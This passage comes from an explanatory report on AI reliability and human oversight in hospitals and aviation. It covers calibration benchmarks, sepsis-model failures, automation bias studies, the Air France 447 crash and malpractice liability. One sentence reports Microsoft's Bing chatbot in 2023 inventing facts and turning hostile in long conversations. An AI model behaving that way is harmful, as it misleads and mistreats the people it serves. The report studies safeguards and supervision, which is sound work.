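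| | Claude 3 Haiku (early 2024) | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Calibration improved most. Claude 3 Haiku's confidence differed from its success rate by an average of 67 points, compared with 11 for GPT-5.5. Discrimination also improved on the airline tasks, but even an AUROC of 0.72 is well below the flagging system's 0.90. If that system flagged 72% of its errors and 28% of its correct answers, which gives the same AUROC of 0.72, it would leave 140 errors unflagged and give reviewers 3,020 cases to check. Reviewers would have to correct five in six of the flagged errors just to match the silent system.

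Progress was slower on the open-ended research questions. Discrimination did not improve noticeably over the 24 months and got worse in some of the newest models. On Princeton's GAIA leaderboard, the most accurate agent, with 79% of answers right, had the lowest AUROC of all 15, at 0.57. A user who checked its least confident answers would have found only slightly more errors than one who checked the same number at random. GPT-5.5 had an AUROC of 0.76 on these questions but a consistency of only 0.60.

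Most models handled failed tools and changed data formats well from the start. Several still had trouble when a request was reworded, particularly on the research questions. The newest models broke far fewer rules in the airline tasks, and wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. That fairly describes the GAIA results but understates the improvement in the airline results, where overall reliability rose from 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.89 for GPT-5.5. This cut the shortfall from a perfect score by nearly two-thirds. The overall score also had little room to rise, because robustness, which makes up a third of it, was already close to its maximum.

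The consistency measure also has a weakness, because it automatically gives a high score to an agent that nearly always fails. On GAIA, the least accurate agent got 13% of answers right and tied for the highest consistency score, 0.84. The measure is therefore most informative for comparing agents with similar accuracy.

### Results from newer models

The tracker does not yet cover models from late 2026, but other tests suggest that the problem persists. In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 1,000 legal questions and the option to abstain. When none of the listed court rulings was correct, the model still chose one 60% of the time, and its confidence in those choices averaged 91%. Abstaining whenever confidence was below 90% removed many of the errors. However, to find such a threshold, a user needs questions from the same kind of work whose answers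 are already known.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalize declining to answer. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67. It answered 79% of questions correctly, which implies that it answered about 12% wrongly and declined the rest. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to more than half. For Gemini 4 Carbon, that share was only 4%. Developers can evidently build models that decline much more often, but a low share does not make a model useful. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that probably declines most hard questions, has the third-lowest share, at 8%.

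A model's abstentions can help predict its errors. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes an experiment in which models answered questions and later could abstain on the same ones. In all 16 combinations of model and question set, they abstained more often on questions they had previously got wrong. This makes abstention a reasonable first filter, though a hospital would still have to measure how many errors got through.

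### Medical language models

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model rated its certainty after answering each question.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
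| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5 but noticeably more overconfident. Calibration varied more by specialty than by model. The average calibration error was 0.041 for skin diseases and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. A confidence threshold that works in a dermatology clinic might therefore let through too many errors in a public health department.

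Small differences in the table mean little, because with only 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model would show a calibration error of a few percentage points by chance. A model that gave 60% confidence and was right 70% of the time would have an ECE of 0.10 because it was too cautious. Boie and colleagues interpret an ECE of 0.10 as at least one confidently wrong recommendation in every ten decisions, which therefore does not follow.

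These were exam questions with one correct option, and newer models now exist. There is little evidence from practice. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of the field, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration, and those that did often found that models were overconfident in wrong answers.

### Whether doctors' confidence is better calibrated

Doctors' confidence is also an unreliable guide to when they are wrong. Ashley Meyer and colleagues (2013) asked 118 general physicians to diagnose four written cases and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The physicians got 55% of the easier cases right and only 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4.

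Researchers sometimes summarise such results with the over–under index, which *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* defines as average confidence minus average accuracy, so zero is ideal. If 6.4 out of 10 means 64%, the physicians in Meyer's study scored about 0.58 on the harder cases. Comparing them with the models in Boie's study, which all scored far closer to zero, is unfair to the physicians because they had to produce a diagnosis for cases chosen to be hard, while the models picked from a list.

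Doctors do better on some familiar tasks. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, clinicians were more accurate and more confident when diagnosing acute ear infections than when diagnosing healthy eardrums or fluid behind the eardrum. The most experienced group was the most confident and the most accurate.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models with one human volunteer on the same 200 general questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had Brier scores of 0.103. The volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random with 25% confidence each time. A comparison with one volunteer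 on general questions is too limited to generalise to doctors at work.

AI can also change how confident doctors are. When radiology residents reread mammograms with AI support, they changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings but their classification in only 9.7%, according to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*. Confidence mostly rose, but no group reread the images without AI, so some of the rise may have come from looking at the image again. If the AI caused it, a hospital could lose a useful warning sign, since residents usually ask a colleague for help only when they have doubts.

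### How a new hospital can break a validated model

The simplest reason a model might fail at a new hospital is a different mix of patients. Suppose a sepsis alarm catches 60% of patients who develop sepsis and wrongly sounds for 10% of those who don't.

| Per 10,000 patients | Hospital where 7% develop sepsis | Hospital where 2% do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 420 | 120 |
| False alarms | 930 | 980 |
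| Chance that an alarm is correct | 31% | 11% |

Nurses who moved from one hospital to the other would find the same alarm correct about a third as often. A model that estimated a 31% risk for each of these patients would be well calibrated in one hospital but would greatly overestimate the risk in the other.

Equipment can cause subtler failures. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUROC was 0.93 on new X-rays from those two sources but 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University. They also found that a model could identify the source of an X-ray almost perfectly from the image. Pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai collection, so traces of the hospital's equipment and procedures could help a model score well without recognising the disease. A new scanner might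 remove those traces or make them misleading.

Differences in medical practice can also affect a model's output. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which the records company Epic released in 2018, used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so the model's score partly reflected that suspicion. If doctors at another hospital ordered antibiotics earlier or later, identical patients would get different scores.

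The first version's failure at the University of Michigan in 2021 was part of a wider pattern. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites independent tests in which its AUROC for telling high-risk from low-risk patients ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's prediction tools performed worse and much more variably in practice than in Epic's own figures.

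In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version did better than the first at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84. Local training appears to help, although Epic also changed the model type and inputs.

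The same sepsis model behaved differently at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to sound the alarm at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could wait until 37. Michigan would miss more cases if it used Emory's threshold, and Emory would get more false alarms if it used Michigan's. Even with suitable thresholds, between 74% and 87% of the patients who triggered an alarm did not develop sepsis.

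The second version also has a form of abstention. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because early scores varied too much. This excluded 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The 60% detection rate applies to the rest, so the model caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

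Language models can also become less accurate when they are given irrelevant material. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 41 questions about financial documents. Each model worked once with only the relevant files and once with those files mixed in with many others. Accuracy fell for all six in the second condition, by between 4 and 18 percentage points. A patient's record also has a few important facts among hundreds of pages, so a test on tidy summaries may overstate how well a model will do with full records.

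Developers calibrate a model's confidence on past cases, and the calibration may fail when the patients or conditions are different. The model may then make more errors and flag a smaller share of them. A hospital should therefore test, on its own patients, how accurate the model is and how reliably it flags its errors, and repeat the test when it buys a new scanner.

### Planning for human and machine weaknesses

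Human errors are hard to predict one by one, but the conditions that cause them are well known. In every hospital and airline, people who have been awake for 20 hours react more slowly and forget things. A manager can see the risk on a roster before anyone makes a mistake. US rules limit a two-pilot airline crew to a maximum of 9 to 14 hours on duty, depending on the start time and number of flights, and require at least ten hours of rest beforehand.

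The evidence for such limits in medicine is mixed. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues (2004) found that interns in intensive care made serious errors 36% more often on a schedule with shifts of at least 24 hours than on one with shorter shifts. But in a later trial across 63 US training programmes, Silber and colleagues (2019) found that patients were no more likely to die where residents could work longer shifts. One plausible reason is that shorter shifts mean more handovers, in which doctors can lose information.

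Checklists address another familiar weakness, which is that people skip steps they know well. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. But when hospitals in Ontario had to adopt surgical checklists, David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths. Staff may tick boxes without doing the checks, so even a well-understood weakness needs a safeguard that people use.

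AI systems do not get tired, but some of their weaknesses, like fatigue in people, depend on conditions that a hospital can measure. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot became erratic in long conversations, inventing facts and turning hostile. Microsoft responded by limiting sessions to five replies, much as employers limit working hours to prevent fatigue. Other safeguards against human error also have rough equivalents for AI.

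| Human weakness | Usual safeguard | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Duty limits and rest | Limits on conversation length or the number of steps |
| Skipped steps | Checklist | A separate program that blocks a prescription until the system has asked about allergies and pregnancy |
| Unfamiliar aircraft or hospital | Type training or induction | A silent trial on local cases, with locally chosen thresholds |
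| Skills that fade or change | Regular checks | Repeat tests on a schedule and after every update |
| Situations beyond one's training | Calling a senior colleague | A monitor that detects unusual inputs and passes the case to a person |

The last row is the hardest to put into practice. Doctors can often guess what a colleague will find difficult, because they find the same things difficult. They can't do this with a model that recognises a stroke every time but underestimates an asthma attack. A monitor can check simple conditions, such as the patient's age or the type of scanner, against the system's operational domain. It is much less likely to detect an unusual combination of ordinary symptoms.

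Human weaknesses also change slowly, so fatigue research from decades ago is still useful for planning rosters. A list of an AI model's weaknesses may be out of date as soon as the developer retrains the model. A hospital could keep a list for each version, but it should rely more on safeguards that don't depend on knowing the model's weaknesses, such as a limit on the dose a system can prescribe.

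## Whether human supervisors catch AI errors

Hospitals and airlines rely most on people to check the system's output. FAA staff review SMART's traffic plans, and doctors check AI-drafted notes and AI-marked scans. How well this protects passengers and patients depends on how many errors the reviewers catch.

If a hospital's AI system errs in 2% of 10,000 cases, it makes 200 errors. A supervisor who catches 90% of them leaves 20, an error rate of 0.2%, while one who catches only half leaves 100, a rate of 1%. Supervisors can also overrule correct answers. If the supervisor who catches half the errors also changes 1% of the 9,800 correct answers to wrong ones, that adds 98 errors, so reviewing all 10,000 cases reduces the total only from 200 to 198.

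### Errors that people and machines share

Doctors may catch a smaller share of a machine's errors than their own accuracy suggests, because a case that is hard for the machine, such as a faint tumour, is often hard for the doctor too. Suppose a tenth of cases are hard, and a doctor working alone gets 90% of all cases right. The doctor would be likely to catch 90% of the machine's errors only if the cases it gets wrong were no harder for the doctor than the rest.

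| | Hard cases | Other cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Doctor's errors when working alone | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |
| System's errors | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Errors that both make | 88 | 2 | 90 |

The doctor catches 110 of the system's 200 errors, which is 55% instead of 90%. The remaining error rate is 0.9% instead of 0.2%.

More generally, if the person errs with probability *a* and the system with probability *b*, the probability that both err on the same case is

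*ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, *ρ* is zero and only *ab* remains. In the example *ρ* is only about 0.17, but that is enough to make the remaining error rate four and a half times as high.

The calculation assumes the doctor judges each case without seeing the machine's answer. Supervisors usually see it, and a wrong answer can lead them into mistakes they would not have made alone.

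### How doctors respond to wrong advice

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies of automation bias from aviation, medicine and the armed forces. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have corrected it. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they argued that people rely too much on machines because attention is limited and people give less of it to a task that a machine usually does well.

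Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
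|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Good suggestions helped the radiologists, which explains part of each gap. Even so, the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly after bad advice. Bad advice from people may have a similar effect. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, physicians lost about as much accuracy when the same wrong advice supposedly came from a human expert.

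An AI system can also mislead its supervisors by failing to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers apparently found unmarked scans reassuring.

Training people to use AI does not reliably prevent them from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour AI course that covered critical evaluation of its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared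 with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the three altered cases account for the whole difference, these doctors scored about 28 points lower on those cases. The loss may have been larger for those who read the suggestions, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course helped.

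Evidence that looks convincing can make wrong advice more dangerous. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

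In 48 cases, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. When physicians thought none of the sources supported the model's answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source did support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and a physician already leaning towards the model's answer may have judged its sources generously. But the result casts doubt on the common hope that doctors will catch errors if the system cites its evidence.

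Most of these experiments gave wrong advice far more often than a good product would, so they measure how easily people can be misled, not how often it happens at work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 estimates with AI advice, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. They were wrong to switch 38 times and right 29 times.

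In a randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model had a more realistic error rate of 2.3% (120 of 5,264 observations). Pathologists became less accurate with AI in 32 observations, and in 12 of these they had adopted the model's error. Accuracy improved with AI more often than it worsened, which is reassuring about total harm. But pathologists didn't necessarily catch the model's other 108 errors, because they may have got some of those cases wrong without AI too.

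### Rare errors and frequent alarms

A supervisor who checks 50 results a day will see an average of one error a day if the system errs in 2% of cases, but about one a month if it errs in 0.1%. People are bad at finding things they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

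If supervisors of AI behaved the same way, reducing a system's error rate from 10% to 1% would cut the errors that reach patients from 1.6% to 0.3%, a fivefold improvement instead of a tenfold one. The better system would still be safer overall, but a hospital that assumed its staff were as alert as before would overestimate the benefit.

Alarms are meant to tell people when to look, but too many false ones cause alarm fatigue, in which staff respond late or stop responding. According to Sánchez, about 88% of alerts from the first Epic Sepsis Model at the University of Michigan were false, so a nurse had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Ignoring such an alarm is partly a sensible response to its record, so telling nurses to be more careful will probably do little. The hospital has to reduce the number of false alarms, which usually means missing more real cases.

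### Air France Flight 447

The crew of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 31 May 2009, had to take over from automation without warning. The automation was conventional software, and Flight Safety Foundation says the flight-control system reacted as its designers intended.

According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigators, the captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02 a.m. Universal Time, and two co-pilots stayed at the controls. At 2:10:05, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against stalling.

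The loss of airspeed readings was temporary, and there was a procedure for it, but the co-pilots did not connect the two. The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected. None of the three recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the first fault.

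BEA attributed the excessive control movements partly to the "startle effect" of the autopilot disconnecting, according to FlightGlobal's *David Learmount discusses the AF447 crash*. The co-pilots had no training in flying manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but no pilot mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The cockpit had no direct display of the angle of attack, which would have shown the stall most clearly.

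The stall warning was confusing because it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the system treated the data as invalid, and it could start again when a pilot lowered the nose. The correct action could therefore seem to cause the stall. Flying's *The Final Chapter* reports that BEA called for a review of how the warning worked at very low speeds.

BEA made 41 recommendations on matters including training, simulators and cockpit design. Air France had known about problems with the probes but had postponed replacing them while it waited for advice from Airbus. It replaced them across its fleet after the crash, according to razomua.media's *17 years after AF447 disaster*. US airline pilots must now use a simulator to practise flying manually with unreliable airspeed and recovering from full stalls. Another fatal crash in 2009, near Buffalo, also contributed to these rules.

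A French court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter in 2023, but an appeals court found both guilty in May 2026 (DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026)).

The Flight 447 accident shows the danger of letting any system work alone until it meets something it cannot handle. The person who takes over gets the hardest cases and has not been following them closely. A radiologist who reads only the scans an AI cannot classify would at least have time to study each one. A doctor called to a deteriorating patient whom software had been managing would be more like Flight 447's captain, with little time to work out what was wrong.

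### Whether people lose skills they stop using

Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation turned off. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures. Supervisors of AI depend heavily on these mental skills.

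The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark possible adenomas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI, they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

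In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients afterward. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. When doctors used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was still below the earlier rate without AI.

Other changes at the centres could explain some of the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme during the study, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have seen different patients or worked faster. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. In Science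 Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also advised against blaming AI alone.

A later trial in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations and found no lasting loss of skill. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of at least five millimetres.

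| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Inexperienced doctors did better while they had AI but apparently learned little from it.

The two studies measured different things, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Doctors who expect help may search less actively, which would be a change of habit rather than a loss of ability. Studies of training are also fairly encouraging. In Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues' *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), doctors who had learned with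 AI later did better than conventionally trained doctors, although the study covered only six doctors in total.

The evidence for lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy is therefore weak. The Polish result still matters for supervision, because doctors who search less actively when they expect help are less likely to notice what the AI has missed.

### When people and AI do better together

Adding a person to an AI system often makes it less accurate. The table compares results from two studies.

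| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnostic reasoning score | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology questions | 71% | About 87% | 83% |

Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work on difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. The small difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. In Chanda's study, the figure for AI alone comes from 192 of the 320 questions, so the comparison is rough.

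*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI gave either the first or the second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with ordinary reference materials, but doctors with AI were again not clearly better than AI alone.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments from many fields and found that people with AI generally did better than people alone but, on average, worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, probably because people who know a task well can tell when to reject the AI's advice.

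Some medical teams that combine people and AI are more accurate than either alone. David Steiner and colleagues (2018) had six pathologists look for spread of breast cancer in lymph nodes, with and without software that outlined suspicious areas. The pathologists found 91% of very small tumours with the software and 83% without it. Their overall accuracy with the software was also higher than the accuracy of the pathologists or the software alone.

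Sánchez suggests that such tasks go better than open-ended diagnosis because the machine's output is easier to check. A pathologist can check an outlined area by looking at it, but a doctor checking a proposed diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning, so it is hard to tell when a machine with more information is wrong. This explanation fits the results, but no trial has tested it directly.

Dividing the work can also help. Christian Leibig and colleagues (2022) at Vara, the maker of the screening software, used past mammograms to simulate a system that decided only the cases where its confidence was high and sent the rest to a radiologist. The AI alone was less accurate than an average radiologist, but the combination found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the radiologist alone. No one checked the AI's confident decisions, so the result depends on its confidence being low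 when it is likely to be wrong.

### AI as the second check

A hospital can reverse the usual roles by having the person decide and the AI look for omissions. Penda's AI Consult works this way, and clinicians' notes contained fewer errors with it.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an AI system can be useful alongside a person even if it would be unsafe alone. He objects to judging models unsafe because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards in a laboratory safety test. He argues that the relevant measure is the joint error rate, which is how often the person and the AI both miss the same hazard.

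Suppose a researcher misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 30%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3). If the researcher is exhausted and misses half, that figure rises to 15%. In this example, the AI catches more hazards that the researcher missed when the researcher is exhausted.

These figures are optimistic because the researcher's and the AI's errors may be correlated and people ignore some warnings. With a correlation of 0.3, the first result rises from 6% to about 11.5% by the formula given earlier. If the errors were independent but the researcher acted on only half of the AI's correct warnings, 13% of hazards would still get through. Radpour acknowledges both problems but treats false warnings as a minor inconvenience compared with missed hazards. The sepsis alarms suggest that false warnings do more harm than that, because they make people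 less likely to act on true ones. Kroll and colleagues argue more broadly that multiplying the failure rates of separate parts gives a false sense of control.

This is a reason to measure the joint error rate of doctors and AI instead of calculating it. A hospital could have doctors work through the same kinds of cases alone and with AI, run the AI alone, and count the errors that remain in each condition. Its count should include correct answers that doctors abandoned because of the AI, which a count of caught errors leaves out.

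The reverse arrangement also has an advantage that the joint rate does not capture. If the AI misses an omission, the patient is no worse off than without the AI, as long as the doctor has worked as carefully as before. Evidence from British breast-screening readers suggests that people may be less careful when they expect a machine to check for them.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

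Asking people to record their own judgement first makes them less dependent on the AI's answer, but not always to good effect. In a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Chanda's physicians also answered alone first, and they still gave up 23 correct answers. Recording a first judgement is still worthwhile because it lets a hospital see when the AI changed a doctor's mind and whether the change was right.

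There is better evidence for showing supervisors how uncertain the AI is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on tests and, for each case, a confidence score with a red, yellow or green light, produced by three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true gain could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

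The trial could not separate the effect of the lights from that of the general accuracy figure. The researchers had also planted the errors, and other models may recognise planted errors more easily than mistakes they would make too. A green light on a mistake the models share could make doctors trust it more. Explanations are a weaker remedy, and *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the harm from biased advice.

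Regular practice without AI seems sensible, and the FAA has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly manually when conditions allow. But practice alone may not be enough in medicine. In the Polish study, doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, yet their detection rate without it fell. Practice may work better if it includes feedback on what the doctor missed, but none of the medical studies described here tested this in a trial.

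Airports use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and shows screeners at once whether they have spotted a fake. This measures each screener's performance and makes targets less rare, which Wolfe's results suggest should help people find them. A hospital could similarly occasionally add a wrong AI answer to a doctor's list. If doctors caught 80 of 100 planted errors, the true detection rate would probably be between 71% and 87%. The hospital would have to reveal each planted error before anyone acted on it, and the planted errors would have to resemble the AI's real ones.

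Limits on workload are the least tested of these remedies. A radiologist who has to check 400 scans in eight hours has 72 seconds for each, which leaves little time to look beyond what the AI has marked. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, however, experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, although time pressure did seem to make the resulting errors larger. To find a suitable limit, a hospital could plant errors, record how many its doctors catch at different speeds, and set the daily list below the point at which they start to miss more.

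## Who is liable when AI contributes to harm

A doctor who fails to catch an AI system's mistake may have to pay damages. Courts ask whether professionals took reasonable care, while for manufacturers they mainly ask whether the product was defective. An AI system that advises a doctor involves both kinds of law, and courts have rarely had to decide how they fit together. The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, knew of no US malpractice case in which AI was central to the claim, according to Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025). Most predictions about liability therefore rely on older cases about conventional software, medical devices and printed charts.

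### How the law treats doctors and hospitals

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence must prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and thereby caused an injury. The patient must show that each of these is more likely than not. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent professional would have done, and other doctors usually testify about it. A bad outcome alone does not prove negligence. If most competent radiologists would have missed the same tumour, the radiologist who missed it was not negligent.

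Doctors could long defend themselves by showing that they had followed the custom of their profession. Custom never protected other industries as strongly. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Malpractice law is moving in the same direction. In May 2024, the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence US judges, approved a restatement of malpractice law that gives custom less weight and invites courts to consider evidence-based guidelines.

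A hospital could one day be negligent for not using AI. Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company told Medical Economics that doctors might be faulted for ignoring a tool their peers use or for relying on it too much. David Simon, a law professor, expects AI to enter the standard of care gradually, one subspecialty at a time. Breast screening is a plausible early candidate, given the results of the MASAI trial.

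An employer is liable for the negligence of its staff at work, even if it chose and trained them carefully. Many US doctors are independent contractors, but courts often hold the hospital liable if the patient reasonably believed the doctor was an employee. A patient can also sue a hospital for its own negligence, such as buying an AI tool without testing it. Patients usually sue several organisations at once. Stempniak's *Patient sues teleradiology firm, claiming CT misread delayed critical stroke care* describes a complaint in Georgia against a hospital and two remote radiology companies.

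The doctor's insurer normally pays any damages, but the payment is recorded in a national database that hospitals check before hiring a doctor. State medical boards can separately discipline the doctor, but they do not compensate the patient.

Most injured patients never sue. Russell Localio and colleagues (1991) matched hospital records with claims in New York and found that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim. Doctors may still strongly fear being sued, but they and their hospitals pay much less than the full cost of the harm caused by negligence.

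### How the law treats pilots, controllers and airlines

The FAA can suspend or revoke a pilot's certificate, and the pilot can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board. Unlike a malpractice claim, a suspension or revocation does not require an injury. In October 2009, two Northwest Airlines pilots flew about 150 miles past Minneapolis while using their laptops. They landed safely, and the FAA revoked their certificates within a week.

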